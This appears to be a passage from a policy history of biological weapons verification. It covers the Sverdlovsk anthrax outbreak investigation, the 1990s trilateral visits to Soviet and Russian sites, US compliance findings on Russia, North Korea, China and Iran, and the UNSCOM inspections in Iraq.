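Russian pathologists who had examined the dead in 1979 still had notes and preserved tissue. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) describes 42 autopsies, which covered most of the known deaths. The pathologists looked for where the infection had entered the body. The lymph nodes that drain the lungs showed bleeding and dead tissue in every case. The nodes that drain the intestines were inflamed in only nine.

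The same study shows why the Soviet photographs had been convincing. Of the 42 bodies, 39 had bleeding lesions in the stomach or intestines, so the damage in the pictures could well have been genuine. But the bacteria had entered through the lungs and reached the gut through the blood. An audience that saw only the intestines could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the victims were infected by food.

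By April 1993 Meselson was reporting these results himself in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*. They showed how the victims had caught anthrax but could not establish where the spores came from.

### The map, the wind and the sheep

Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993 to learn where each victim had been in early April 1979 (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team used other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. The team compared it with gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families.

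The team counted 66 deaths and identified 11 survivors. The death count excludes three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and includes one unidentified man. Earlier figures had varied widely.

| Deaths | Who gave the figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | CIA, October 1979 | A Soviet émigré |
| About 1,000 | *Possev*, January 1980 | An anonymous report |
| Hundreds | US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Intelligence reports |
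| 64 | Soviet doctors, 1988 | The official account |
| 66 | Meselson and colleagues, 1994 | Compensation list, autopsies and graves |

The first rumour to reach the CIA was much closer to the final count of 66 deaths than the figures another US intelligence agency published seven years later. Some later writers give 68, the number of names on the uncorrected list. The true total could be somewhat higher than 66, but probably not by much, because 46 of the 48 people recorded as dead in hospital lists that the team found separately were already on the compensation list.

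The team knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked (by coincidence, 66 was also the number of deaths). They mapped each one's probable daytime location in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three other patients lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there.

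The cases of five army reservists helped to establish the date of the accident. The men lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended daytime classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of 2 April, and the men went home each evening. If they caught anthrax at the base, they were exposed on or after that day.

The team then obtained wind records for the city's airport from an archive in Colorado. Between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the airport's reports showed a wind from that direction.

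Livestock had died in six villages to the south, all along an extension of the same line and up to 50 kilometres from the compound. In Abramovo, the most distant, a veterinary report recorded the first two dead sheep on 5 April. Anthrax deaths among animals before 2 April would have supported the Soviet account. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered in another village on 28 March, but the team found no diagnosis of anthrax for any animal before 5 April.

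An escape from Compound 19 explains the whole pattern of cases, including the cluster at the ceramics factory, which also lay in the strip. Soviet doctors had blamed that cluster on bad meat sold at the factory, which could explain the cases there. But to explain the rest, the meat would also have had to reach reservists from other districts and sheep in distant villages, all along a line that matched the wind on one particular day.

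The study also corrected the American version. The Defense Intelligence Agency had described an explosion, aircraft spraying disinfectant and a response run entirely by the military. Meselson and colleagues found that military personnel had taken little or no part in the public health measures. They also concluded that people could fall ill weeks after breathing in spores, so a single day's exposure could account for the later deaths without any infected meat. The CIA's analysts had apparently been wrong to add intestinal cases that their sources had not mentioned.

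None of the patients the team identified was younger than 24, and the team could not say whether young people had been outside the cloud or were less susceptible.

Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian general who had worked at Compound 19, still rejected the findings in 1998. He said that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that the effects of a single release would have ended in two or three days. But the compensation list included five people who lived in Compound 19.

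### What DNA could add

In *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (1998), Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues tested preserved tissue from 11 of the dead using PCR, which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to study. Tissue from all 11 contained genes of disease-causing anthrax. The team also examined a stretch of DNA that varies between strains and, surprisingly, found at least four of the five versions then known.

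A single strain carries only one version, so the victims had apparently been exposed to several strains, which is hard to reconcile with a single contaminated lot of bone meal. The Soviet doctors had said that the bacteria from patients, meat, carcasses and feed all belonged to the same strain, but they had used only elementary tests. BioWorld (1998), a biotechnology news service, reported that the result further weakened the contaminated-meat explanation.

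Yevstigneyev used the finding to argue against a bomb, asking why one would contain four strains. But Meselson and colleagues had not proposed a bomb, and an institute could have held several strains for many reasons, including vaccine research. Jackson and colleagues also found mostly live vaccine in tissue from one vaccination site, so not every trace of anthrax in a victim's body came from the air.

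Ten years later, Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues identified a dominant strain in the outbreak, which belonged to a large group found across Europe and Asia (*Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, 2008). This was consistent with claims that the Soviet program had originally taken its strain from a wild rodent.

Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed most of a genome from the tissue of two victims. This was difficult because preservation had damaged the DNA, and only about 1.2 percent of what they sequenced came from anthrax. To check the genome's quality, they looked for 329 known genetic markers that the strain should have carried, and found all of them. They then compared the genome with those of 193 other strains. Its closest relatives were two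 vaccine strains, and most of the others in its group came from animals that had died of anthrax. They found no sign of genetic engineering.

The two specimens also showed no mixture of strains. But they had shown none in 1998, so the genome study neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result for the other victims.

Sahl and colleagues concluded that the Soviet program had used a natural strain and changed it very little. That conclusion depends on knowing from other evidence that the spores came from a weapons site. An analyst who had only the genome could just as easily have taken it as evidence of a natural outbreak. Clear traces of engineering would have been strong evidence of laboratory work, but finding none gives little reason to rule out a weapons program.

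### Thirteen years without access

Most of the evidence that settled the question existed by the summer of 1979. Pathologists had the tissue, relatives knew where the victims had worked, and the April weather was on record. Foreign investigators could not reach most of this evidence because Sverdlovsk was a restricted military area and Soviet officials refused to let outsiders investigate there. Meselson's early requests failed, and his invitation in 1986 got him only to Moscow. He reached Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Boris Yeltsin, once the region's Communist Party chief, had admitted the military's responsibility.

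Governments and scientists also missed chances to resolve the matter. Leaks from the White House turned it into a public accusation before the Soviet reply arrived in March 1980, and some people thought this had ruined any hope of settling it quietly. Washington kept most of its evidence secret, so outside scientists could not test it. Apparently nobody abroad wrote to the two Moscow doctors who had published the 1980 article, although it gave their professional addresses. Meselson doubted that a letter would have achieved much.

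A similar outbreak today might be easier to recognise early. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a 2026 paper, notes that natural human anthrax is almost always a skin infection, so a cluster of inhalation cases should raise suspicion at once. Laboratories can also compare strains far faster than they could in 1979. But they still need samples and reliable patient histories, which a government can withhold. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but this power does not cover an accident at a country's own institute.

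### From a release to a purpose

Even a complete outbreak investigation may not show whether the work behind it broke the treaty. Meselson and colleagues wrote at the end of their paper that they still did not know what work was being done at the compound or what had caused the escape. Officials at the compound told the Russian press that in 1979 they had been developing a better vaccine, which would have been lawful. The map, the autopsies and the DNA are all consistent with that claim.

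The amount released might have helped show whether the work was offensive or defensive, but nobody measured it at the time, and later estimates differed widely. Meselson's estimate was small enough to be consistent with defensive research. American intelligence analysts put the amount much higher, and Bill Patrick, the weapons veteran who had questioned Ken Alibek, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The estimates depended on uncertain assumptions about how people respond to exposure, so neither side could prove its case from the number of victims.

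In one of its first confidence-building declarations, in 1987, the Soviet Union also described the site as an institute that held no pathogens and studied how diseases of military importance spread. The site may have held no pathogens by then, because the program had moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk after the accident. Alibek later said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Outsiders had to rely on insiders like him to learn the purpose of the work.

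## Visits to Soviet and Russian sites, and the dispute since

British and American experts visited Soviet institutes in January 1991, well over a year before Matthew Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection had given them a good idea of what to look for. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) gives a detailed account of the visits. It was written by David Kelly, a British microbiologist and the only person who took part in all of them, including the return visits to Western sites. The teams' own reports were still secret when he wrote it. Kelly describes the outcome as a dramatic failure, even though he was partly judging his own work.

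| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | British and American | Institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and Swiftwater, in the United States |
| October 1993 | British and American | Pokrov and Berdsk |
| January 1994 | British and American | Omutninsk, and Obolensk again |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and the Plum Island animal disease centre, in the United States |
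| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, in Liverpool |

### The first visits

President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised Pasechnik's information directly with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their three countries were the BWC's depositaries, the states that hold its official documents, and they thought it was up to them to settle the matter. In 1990 Gorbachev invited the British and Americans to see Biopreparat's institutes. He set no conditions at first, but by the end of the year Soviet negotiators expected visits in return.

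The governments then had to agree on the number of sites, the length of each visit, the size of the team, what it could record and even which vaccinations its members needed. According to Kelly, the hosts used this time to clean up the institutes and prepare cover stories.

The visitors still found a lot that the cover stories did not explain. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers, which are sealed spaces for studying airborne germs. At the Vector institute in Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to working on the smallpox virus, which only two laboratories in the world, in Atlanta and Moscow, had international approval to hold. Senior officials then contradicted the staff. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that chambers built for explosive tests were for agricultural projects and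 that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

Strict containment alone would have been weak evidence, since any laboratory that studies plague needs it. The test chambers were stronger evidence because few agricultural projects would need a room that can contain an explosion. The contradiction over smallpox was also useful, and the visitors could only have learned of it by talking to staff at the site.

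In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites, three of which had belonged to the weapons program that President Nixon ended in 1969. The team saw decaying storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict weapon-filling lines. It also saw working outdoor test grids at Dugway in Utah, which the Americans had used for defensive work around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The Soviet side declared that the United States had kept its program in reserve. Kelly calls this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. Ken Alibek, who took part in the visits on the Soviet side, confirmed after defecting that his colleagues had deceived the foreign teams.

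### Yeltsin's admission and the joint statement

Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet program had existed. The US State Department (2025) dates this announcement to 11 April. Kelly thinks the visits encouraged Yeltsin to make it and influenced his decision to give up the right to retaliate with biological weapons against a biological attack, which the Soviet Union had reserved under the Geneva Protocol.

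The admission left Russia's current activities in question. In August 1992, after receiving new information from a defector, Britain and the United States protested to Russia about Pasechnik's former institute. The three governments met in Moscow the next month and issued a joint statement on 14 September, known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said in the statement that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines, closed its test facilities and abolished the Defence Ministry department in charge of the program. It also agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time.

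The governments also planned six working groups, on subjects such as exchanging information about past programs and converting weapons plants to civilian use. Apart from the visits to non-military sites, none of these plans produced results. Negotiators were soon preoccupied with the terms for visiting military sites, and they never agreed on them.

Yeltsin had also ordered an inquiry into the Leningrad institute, in what was by then St Petersburg, and British and American observers attended it in November 1992. The commission consisted of senior Russian academics, but Kelly recalls that the foreign observers asked all the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work. The observers thought the inquiry was superficial and were unhappy about the work still going on at the institute.

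### What the later visits found

Under the rules for the next visits, visitors had to give only 24 hours' notice and a written statement of their concerns. However, an agreement of May 1993 introduced managed access, which allows a host to restrict what visitors see to protect secrets unrelated to weapons. The agreement also limited recording and sampling.

Each round of visits covered only four sites, so the definition of a site mattered. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that interested the visitors. The Russians defined each site by its legal ownership and would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. At Pokrov, they denied that the site had any connection with an associated research institute.

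Even so, the teams found evidence at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk of activity after 1975, when the treaty came into force. They saw large-scale production areas in buildings hardened against attack, aerosol test chambers, containment much stricter than the current work required, and space for weapons-filling lines. A wish to protect vaccine production in a war would not explain the space for filling lines, though it might explain the hardened buildings.

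These findings were mostly about the past. They supported what Pasechnik had said about the sites he knew and made the rest of his account more credible. But Kelly says the teams never found a "smoking gun", and they couldn't establish whether the program had ended. Some equipment at Obolensk was gone and some plants had changed their products, but Kelly attributes much of the conversion at places like Obolensk to Russian institutes' shortage of money in those years. An inspector who found a plant making harmless products couldn't tell whether its managers had given up weapons or only needed the income.

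### How the process ended

In early 1994 Russian teams visited three more American sites and one in Britain. At Vigo, Indiana, they saw a plant that had been built to produce anthrax in the Second World War and had long since fallen into disrepair. Pfizer, the drug company that owned the site, feared for its commercial secrets and let the Russians into Vigo and its plant at Groton, Connecticut, only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits probably revealed nothing of commercial value, but they alarmed the American drug industry. He counts its reaction among the reasons the United States rejected a verification agreement for the BWC in 2001.

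The visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much better. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, when in fact it had packaged a vaccine for British troops. With advice from government officials, the company gave the visitors the access they asked for. Kelly, at least, thought the company had shown that it had never done prohibited work.

Diplomats from the three countries met in London in April 1994 to discuss rules for future visits. The proposed rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programs, but Russia did not give one in return. Its presentation in Moscow that October fell far short of what the other two expected. In 1995 the parties also disagreed about sites that had been active before 1975, and they resolved none of their earlier disagreements.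 In April 1996 Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, wrote to Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state. Christopher never replied, and the process ended.

### Could the visits have succeeded?

One explanation for the failure is political. The visitors did their technical work well. A team of at most 15 people, including interpreters and support staff, saw through the preparations at the sites despite having very little experience of arms control inspections. But they needed their governments to insist on access to the military sites and a full account of the program, and the United States and Britain had other business with Russia in the 1990s, some of it more likely to produce results. Kelly blames the collapse on a "lack of collective resolve", and the unanswered letter suggests that Russia was not the only party to lose interest.

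Others doubt that more pressure would have been enough. An article in openDemocracy argues that an inspection may be inconclusive because there is so much dual-use equipment and lawful defensive research.

During its visit to the United States, the Soviet team saw fermenters, filling lines and working test grids, and drew the conclusion that suited its government. Western visitors had seen some of the same kinds of equipment in the Soviet Union. The American equipment was mostly old and broken, which should have mattered a great deal, but a visitor determined to find a mothballed program could still claim to have found one.

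Kelly himself supplies much of the evidence for these doubts. He writes that, without an honest declaration from the host, visitors had to judge what they saw against intelligence, and that information from defectors was crucial. Political opinions could also affect how people interpreted the technical findings, and Western experts disagreed about whether the Russian program was active, dormant or beyond revival. Managed access did not help either, because visitors wondered what was behind a closed door.

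Reciprocity gave the hosts a way to delay and deflect, because each foreign visit entitled them to one in return and gave them an opportunity to make accusations against the West. Kelly regarded the demand for reciprocal visits as the first step in the loss of British and American confidence, and thought tougher negotiators might have avoided it. But he also believed that it kept the process going and may have helped Moscow persuade the directors of secret institutes to let foreigners in. So refusing reciprocity might not have produced more visits.

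On balance, the political explanation works best for the sites the teams saw. With Pasechnik's information, they needed only a few days on site to show that the cover stories were false. More pressure might have gained them more access, but to show that a program had ended, Russia would also have had to provide a full account that visitors could check. Kelly wanted this account in writing if possible. He noted that the yearly declarations cover only research and development since 1946, which is too little to judge the scale of a program or whether a state has dismantled it.

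### What the threat-reduction programs learned

After 1991 the United States also paid to secure or dismantle weapons sites in the former Soviet Union, through a Defense Department program called Cooperative Threat Reduction. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow offered former weapons scientists civilian work so that they would not sell their skills to other governments.

According to Kelly, these efforts gave outsiders some confidence that sites were closing and scientists were staying put. But they rarely revealed much about the old program and could not verify that Russia was keeping the treaty. A scientist who accepts a grant for vaccine research has to account only for that research, not for earlier work. Kelly was also troubled that many of Biopreparat's senior directors, who had been directly involved in the illegal work, still held their posts.

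Soviet weapons sites were easier to dismantle outside Russia. The trilateral talks had never solved the problem of access to sites in other former Soviet republics, but in October 2001, according to SIPRI, the United States agreed to give Uzbekistan up to $6 million to dismantle former weapons facilities and destroy any germs left on Vozrozhdeniye Island, the old Soviet test site. The Uzbek government had inherited the site from the Soviet Union and presumably had little reason to protect Soviet secrets.

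Researchers also learned a great deal once they could visit the old sites and talk to former staff. Smithson, for example, visited 16 of the program's facilities. Such access helps researchers reconstruct a program that has ended, but it is much less useful for learning about institutes that still do not admit visitors.

Suspicions about Russia also hampered the contact that might have helped to reduce them. Jenni Rissanen (2002), writing in the same yearbook as Kelly, reported that the American government declined in April 2002 to certify that Russia was complying with the BWC, and that this hindered threat-reduction work there.

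### The military institutes

None of the trilateral teams visited a Russian military biological site. According to the State Department, the main ones are still closed to outsiders, and Russia has never listed a Defence Ministry site in its yearly BWC declarations. Russia has also criminalized disclosing information about the Soviet program, so a scientist who spoke out as Pasechnik did would be taking a serious risk. Smithson notes that Russia now bans all independent media, which leaves a worried scientist no reporter at home to turn to.

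Satellite images can still show new buildings. Most attention goes to the institute at Sergiev Posad-6, near Moscow, where the Soviet army once studied viruses for use as weapons. The State Department puts the cost of renovating it at several million dollars and says that work continued in 2024. NTI's *Risky Business* summarises an article on satellite images that show a large expansion of the site, consistent with a high-containment laboratory. The site's commander, Sergey Borisevich, has called it the "backbone of the country's biological defense system".

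The images support his explanation and the American one equally well, because a defensive institute would need the same kind of laboratory. But his explanation is hard to reconcile with Russia's declarations. Each year Russia reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research, and a major new biodefence laboratory would surely count as new. The construction is therefore good evidence that Russia's declarations are incomplete, but weaker evidence of a weapons program, because armies often keep defensive work secret too.

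In late August 2026, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said that a laboratory on Russia's Lisiy Island might be doing research related to biological weapons, The New Voice of Ukraine reported. A few days later, RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* linked the facility to an institute accused of weapons work for the Russian military. Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Russian-language service, identified it as the Centre for Experimental Physiology, built between 2021 and 2025 on an island in a reservoir, and found that a military man runs it. Outsiders can check the construction dates and the director's career. The claim about weapons comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has an obvious interest in making it.

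### What the United States alleges

The State Department publishes a yearly report on how well other countries keep their arms control agreements. In the first report, in 1984, it accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive biological program, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, compared recent editions and found that Russia was the only country in the BWC section in 2018, that other countries appeared in 2019, and that the language on China, Iran and Russia became stronger in 2020. By April 2021 the department was stating outright that Russia "maintains an offensive" program, as quoted by NDU Press (2023).

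The edition of April 2025 covers events in 2024 and discusses four countries.

| State | Finding | Main evidence published | Yearly declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive program, in breach of Articles I and II | Renovation at Sergiev Posad; closed military sites; no proof that it dismantled the Soviet program | Every year, with "nothing new to declare" on biodefence |
| North Korea | Has an offensive program, in breach of Articles I and II | Ability to produce and genetically engineer agents; purchases of dual-use equipment | One, in 1990, with nothing to report |
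| China | Concerns under Article I; too little information to judge Article II | Military research on toxins; an earlier weapons program that it never disclosed | Every year since 1989 |
| Iran | Concerns under Article I; has not given up its intention to do offensive research | Toxin research; production capacity; work at universities linked to the military | Two since 2011, both incomplete |

The department defines a biological warfare program as an effort that a country's leaders have approved. This helps explain why it treats Iran differently from Russia and North Korea. It believes Iran could turn its civilian research to weapons on demand, but says it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option.

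The State Department's finding on North Korea is one of its strongest, but the published evidence for it is the weakest. Almost all of that evidence concerns what the country could do, and many states without weapons programs can also grow bacteria and edit genes. The case against Russia is better because it starts from a program that certainly existed and that Russia has never fully accounted for. Even so, renovating an old institute does not show what its staff do now. The department notes that it may provide more information at a higher classification, so its secret evidence may be much stronger, but nobody outside government can judge that.

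The drafting also looks careless. The department finds that China "previously engaged" in worrying activities, but the analysis below that finding describes toxin research in 2024. The department also complains that Russia's military sites are closed "nearly 30 years" after Yeltsin's 1992 decree, though 33 years had passed, so the sentence may come from an older edition. Its claim to have addressed Iran's compliance every year since 1993 conflicts with the Center's finding that only Russia appeared in 2018, unless the department is counting classified versions.

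The State Department adds that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. That is very likely true, but it would be true of any country with competent biologists and computers, so it is not evidence that China is doing so.

Commentators sometimes drop the State Department's qualifications. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) states that Russia and North Korea "are known to possess" active offensive programs, and offers no evidence. The department writes "assesses", which marks the claim as a judgement.

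### How the accused governments answer

Russia's defenders mostly respond with accusations of their own. In *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow academic accuses the United States of double standards in its charges. The article points to three secret biodefence projects that the United States left out of its declarations, including one that rebuilt and tested a Soviet biological bomb. It also quotes Igor Kirillov, the general who commanded Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, as saying in 2024 that American opposition to international verification makes it impossible to check American laboratories.

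The complaint about the secret projects is fair, because they show that a country can hide work it considers defensive. But if that excuses Russia's silence about Sergiev Posad, it also excuses America's, and then neither country's declarations can reassure anyone. Kirillov's argument also applies to Russia's military institutes, which his government kept closed throughout the trilateral process.

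Germany failed to submit a declaration in 2026 for the first time in 40 years, and the same article treats this as support for Russian suspicions about German activity in Ukraine. The State Department similarly says that gaps in Iran's reports add to the uncertainty about Iranian research. Only 100 states submitted declarations in 2026, down from a record 122 the year before, so this reasoning would put almost half the treaty's members under suspicion.

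China, Iran and North Korea have responded mainly through what they declare or omit. China has never declared an offensive program, but the State Department believes it had one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production at two sites before 1972. If so, the program continued for several years after China joined the treaty in 1984. Iran has said it has no biodefence program but has carried out "some defensive studies". North Korea has sent no reports since an empty one in 1990.

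None of these statements is detailed enough to confirm or refute the American claims, and the United States has done little to get more detailed ones. By its own account, it held no talks with Russia or Iran about compliance in 2024. But in May of that year it imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons, and on four companies that supported them.

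## Iraq, 1991 to 1995: inspectors find a hidden program

In August 1991, seven months after British and American experts first toured Biopreparat's institutes, a United Nations team arrived in Iraq to look for biological weapons. Iraq had lost the Gulf War earlier that year and the UN Security Council had set the terms, so the team did not have to offer Iraq return visits or bargain over which buildings it could enter.

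### What the inspectors could do

Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council adopted on 3 April 1991, led to the creation of the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). UNSCOM was to find Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles and oversee their destruction, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear program. The resolution covered laboratories and factories as well as weapons, and it gave Iraq 15 days to declare what it had.

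The UN and Iraq agreed on the inspectors' rights in an exchange of letters in May 1991. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), a history by the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, lists these rights. Inspectors could go anywhere in the country without notice, including sites Iraq had not declared. They could also interview people, copy records, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad for analysis.

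The BWC gives its members none of these rights, and the prospect of a veto had helped deter them from complaining to the Security Council, as *Biological Inspections in Iraq* (2014) noted. In Iraq's case the Council had already acted. It had also given Iraq a financial reason to disarm, because the embargo on Iraqi oil would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met its obligations. The British and American teams in Russia had no comparable way to press their hosts.

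UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* cautions that inspectors' power to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a model for future inspections, because it came out of a war and depended on the Security Council's permanent members staying united. Even in Iraq this power had limits, because the UN had also promised to respect Iraqi sovereignty, and Iraq cited sovereignty concerns when it contested visits to security and presidential sites. UNSCOM also had no more than a dozen officers and experts at headquarters in its first months, and most of the inspectors whom governments lent it took part in only one or two missions.

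### A small program with civilian cover

Smithson estimates that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked in the Iraqi program, against 65,000 in the Soviet one. The Iraqi program therefore had far fewer people who might talk. A handful of people made the important decisions, and the most powerful was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran Iraq's military industries. The Technical Research Centre was responsible for the biological work. It had started as a branch of the security service and moved with Kamel when he took over the arms industry.

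Iraq's main biological weapons production plant, Al Hakam, stood in the desert about 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Iraq built it between March and December 1988, without foreign contractors. In May 1991 Iraq described it as a civilian plant that would later produce vaccines or products such as single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. By 1995 Iraq was saying the plant had only ever been meant to make animal feed.

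Other sites needed less of a cover story because they were civilian. A foreign company had built the plant at Al Dawrah, in the suburbs of Baghdad, to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock disease common in Iraq. The weapons program took over the plant in 1990 and suspended vaccine production. The halt might have been recognized as a sign of weapons work, but the war began only months later and would have given Iraq an innocent explanation. The program also used an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah, which needed little alteration.

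Iraq did much of the buying through the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division. Smithson places this office in the Ministry of Trade, while UNMOVIC describes it as a purchasing unit for the Technical Research Centre that acted as a front company. Either way, foreign suppliers would have seen an ordinary government trading agency. Iraq also bought laboratory equipment and materials for the program through its ministries of health, agriculture and oil.

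### What the coalition bombed

The American-led coalition attacked several suspected biological sites in early 1991. The table compares its choices with what UNMOVIC later reported.

| Site | In the 1991 air war | Part in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Salman Pak | Bombed and badly damaged | Research and small-scale production |
| Al Hakam | Not targeted | Main production plant |
| Al Dawrah vaccine plant | Not targeted | Production from late 1990 |
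| Al Fudaliyah research centre | Not targeted | Production in 1990 |
| Al Taji animal-feed plant | Not targeted | Production in 1988 |
| Abu Ghraib baby milk factory | Bombed | None reported |
| Al Kindi veterinary company | Bombed | Earlier source of equipment for Al Hakam |

The coalition therefore hit one of the program's five sites and missed the most important one. It had some grounds for striking Al Kindi, because Iraq had moved production equipment from there to Al Hakam in 1988, but the information behind the strike was out of date by 1991.

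Intelligence was no better after the war. Governments sent UNSCOM the names of more suspected sites, some supposedly underground. The inspectors visited them, but none had been part of the biological program. The lists did not include Al Hakam, Al Dawrah or Al Fudaliyah, which had been part of it.

UNSCOM got its first useful leads from Iraq. In April 1991 the government declared that it had no biological weapons program, but in May it listed some civilian facilities that worked with microbes or had equipment for growing them. The list included Al Hakam and three other sites. Iraq lied about their purpose at the time but later admitted that it had used them for weapons.

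### Al Hakam under inspection

Iraq used the roughly four months between the resolution and the first biological inspection to clean the sites and remove documents. When the team arrived in August, officials admitted only that Salman Pak had housed some military research. They later described this research as a defensive project that had ten staff and had produced ten research papers.

Inspectors were suspicious of Al Hakam when they first visited in September 1991. They noted air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-like buildings, long distances between parts of the site, and signs that Iraq had built it in a great hurry. The economic case for making animal feed there was weak. But their samples tested negative at the one laboratory that examined them, and they also found so little protection against escaping germs that they thought nobody would make dangerous microbes there. They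 made only one limited visit in each of the next two years.

UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* traces that mistake to the inspectors' background. They were weapons experts who knew Western laboratory safety standards and assumed that Iraq would follow them. Iraqi scientists later explained that they had accepted more risk. American analysts had made much the same mistake about Vozrozhdeniye Island.

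UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), which went to the Security Council in April, pointed out that Al Hakam's original design had expensive safety features that an animal-feed factory would not need. For example, the building that Iraq called an animal house had filters for incoming and outgoing air, which Iraq said were to stop animal diseases from spreading. A potential supplier said Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratory building. Iraq denied it, and when UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan, officials said that particular page was missing.

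Inspectors first doubted that Al Hakam was a weapons plant because its containment was so poor, but later decided that it had more containment than a feed plant would need. Both observations could be accurate, but the second was more useful because it tested Iraq's claim that the plant made feed. UNMOVIC recommended that inspection teams include specialists in fields such as single-cell protein, who would know what design, staff and budget to expect at a real plant. UNSCOM also asked Iraq for any public announcement of the project. Iraq could not produce one, although it said it had intended Al Hakam to be among the largest plants of its kind in the world.

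The inspectors were wrong about the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah for longer. They visited it between 1991 and 1995 and recognised that it could make biological agents, but concluded that it was legitimate because nobody seemed to have modified it. They did not take extensive samples there until Iraq had confessed.

### The growth-media balance

Evidence about growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow microbes, ended Iraq's denial. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, far less than bulk production of bacteria requires. In autumn 1994, according to FAS, UNSCOM reviewed all its findings and tried to draw up a material balance, a comparison of what Iraq had acquired with what it could show it had used, lost or still held.

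Inspectors had found original packaging in Iraq that identified a foreign supplier, and the supplier told them what types of media it had sold and how much. UNSCOM set out the result in its April report. The figures below for five years of hospital use and for the final remainder are calculated from the report's numbers.

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | About 39 tonnes | Purchases by the import division |
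| Still in Iraq | About 22 tonnes | Stocks that UNSCOM found |
| Missing | About 17 tonnes | 39 minus 22 |
| Most that hospitals would use in five years | 1 tonne | Iraq's figure of under 200 kilograms a year |
| Missing even after that allowance | About 16 tonnes | 17 minus 1 |

Five years is a fair allowance because the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five. At 200 kilograms a year, Iraqi hospitals would have needed almost two centuries to use the whole purchase. The allowance is also generous to Iraq, since the Ministry of Health had its own import office and was still buying the usual small quantities of media.

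Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. It said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it, together with the paperwork, after the war. UNSCOM could test this story against other facts:

- Iraq had bought only a few types of media in bulk, and these did not include the ones that hospitals use most.
- It had bought them in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Media spoils quickly once a package is open, so hospitals normally buy a kilogram or less at a time.
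- None of the missing media had supposedly gone to hospitals in areas without riots, such as Baghdad.
- Nobody had resupplied the hospitals that lost their stock, although Iraq still had tonnes of the same media in good condition.
- Iraq had bought more in 1989 and 1990, so the 1988 order was not a one-off.
- Iraq had produced documents for the deliveries and then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

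Any one of these might have had an innocent explanation, but together they left the riot story with very little support. The balance is persuasive partly because Iraq controlled few of the figures. A foreign company had records of the imports, and inspectors could weigh the stocks themselves. Iraq did supply the figure for hospital use, but even if actual use had been ten times higher, about 7 tonnes would have remained unexplained.

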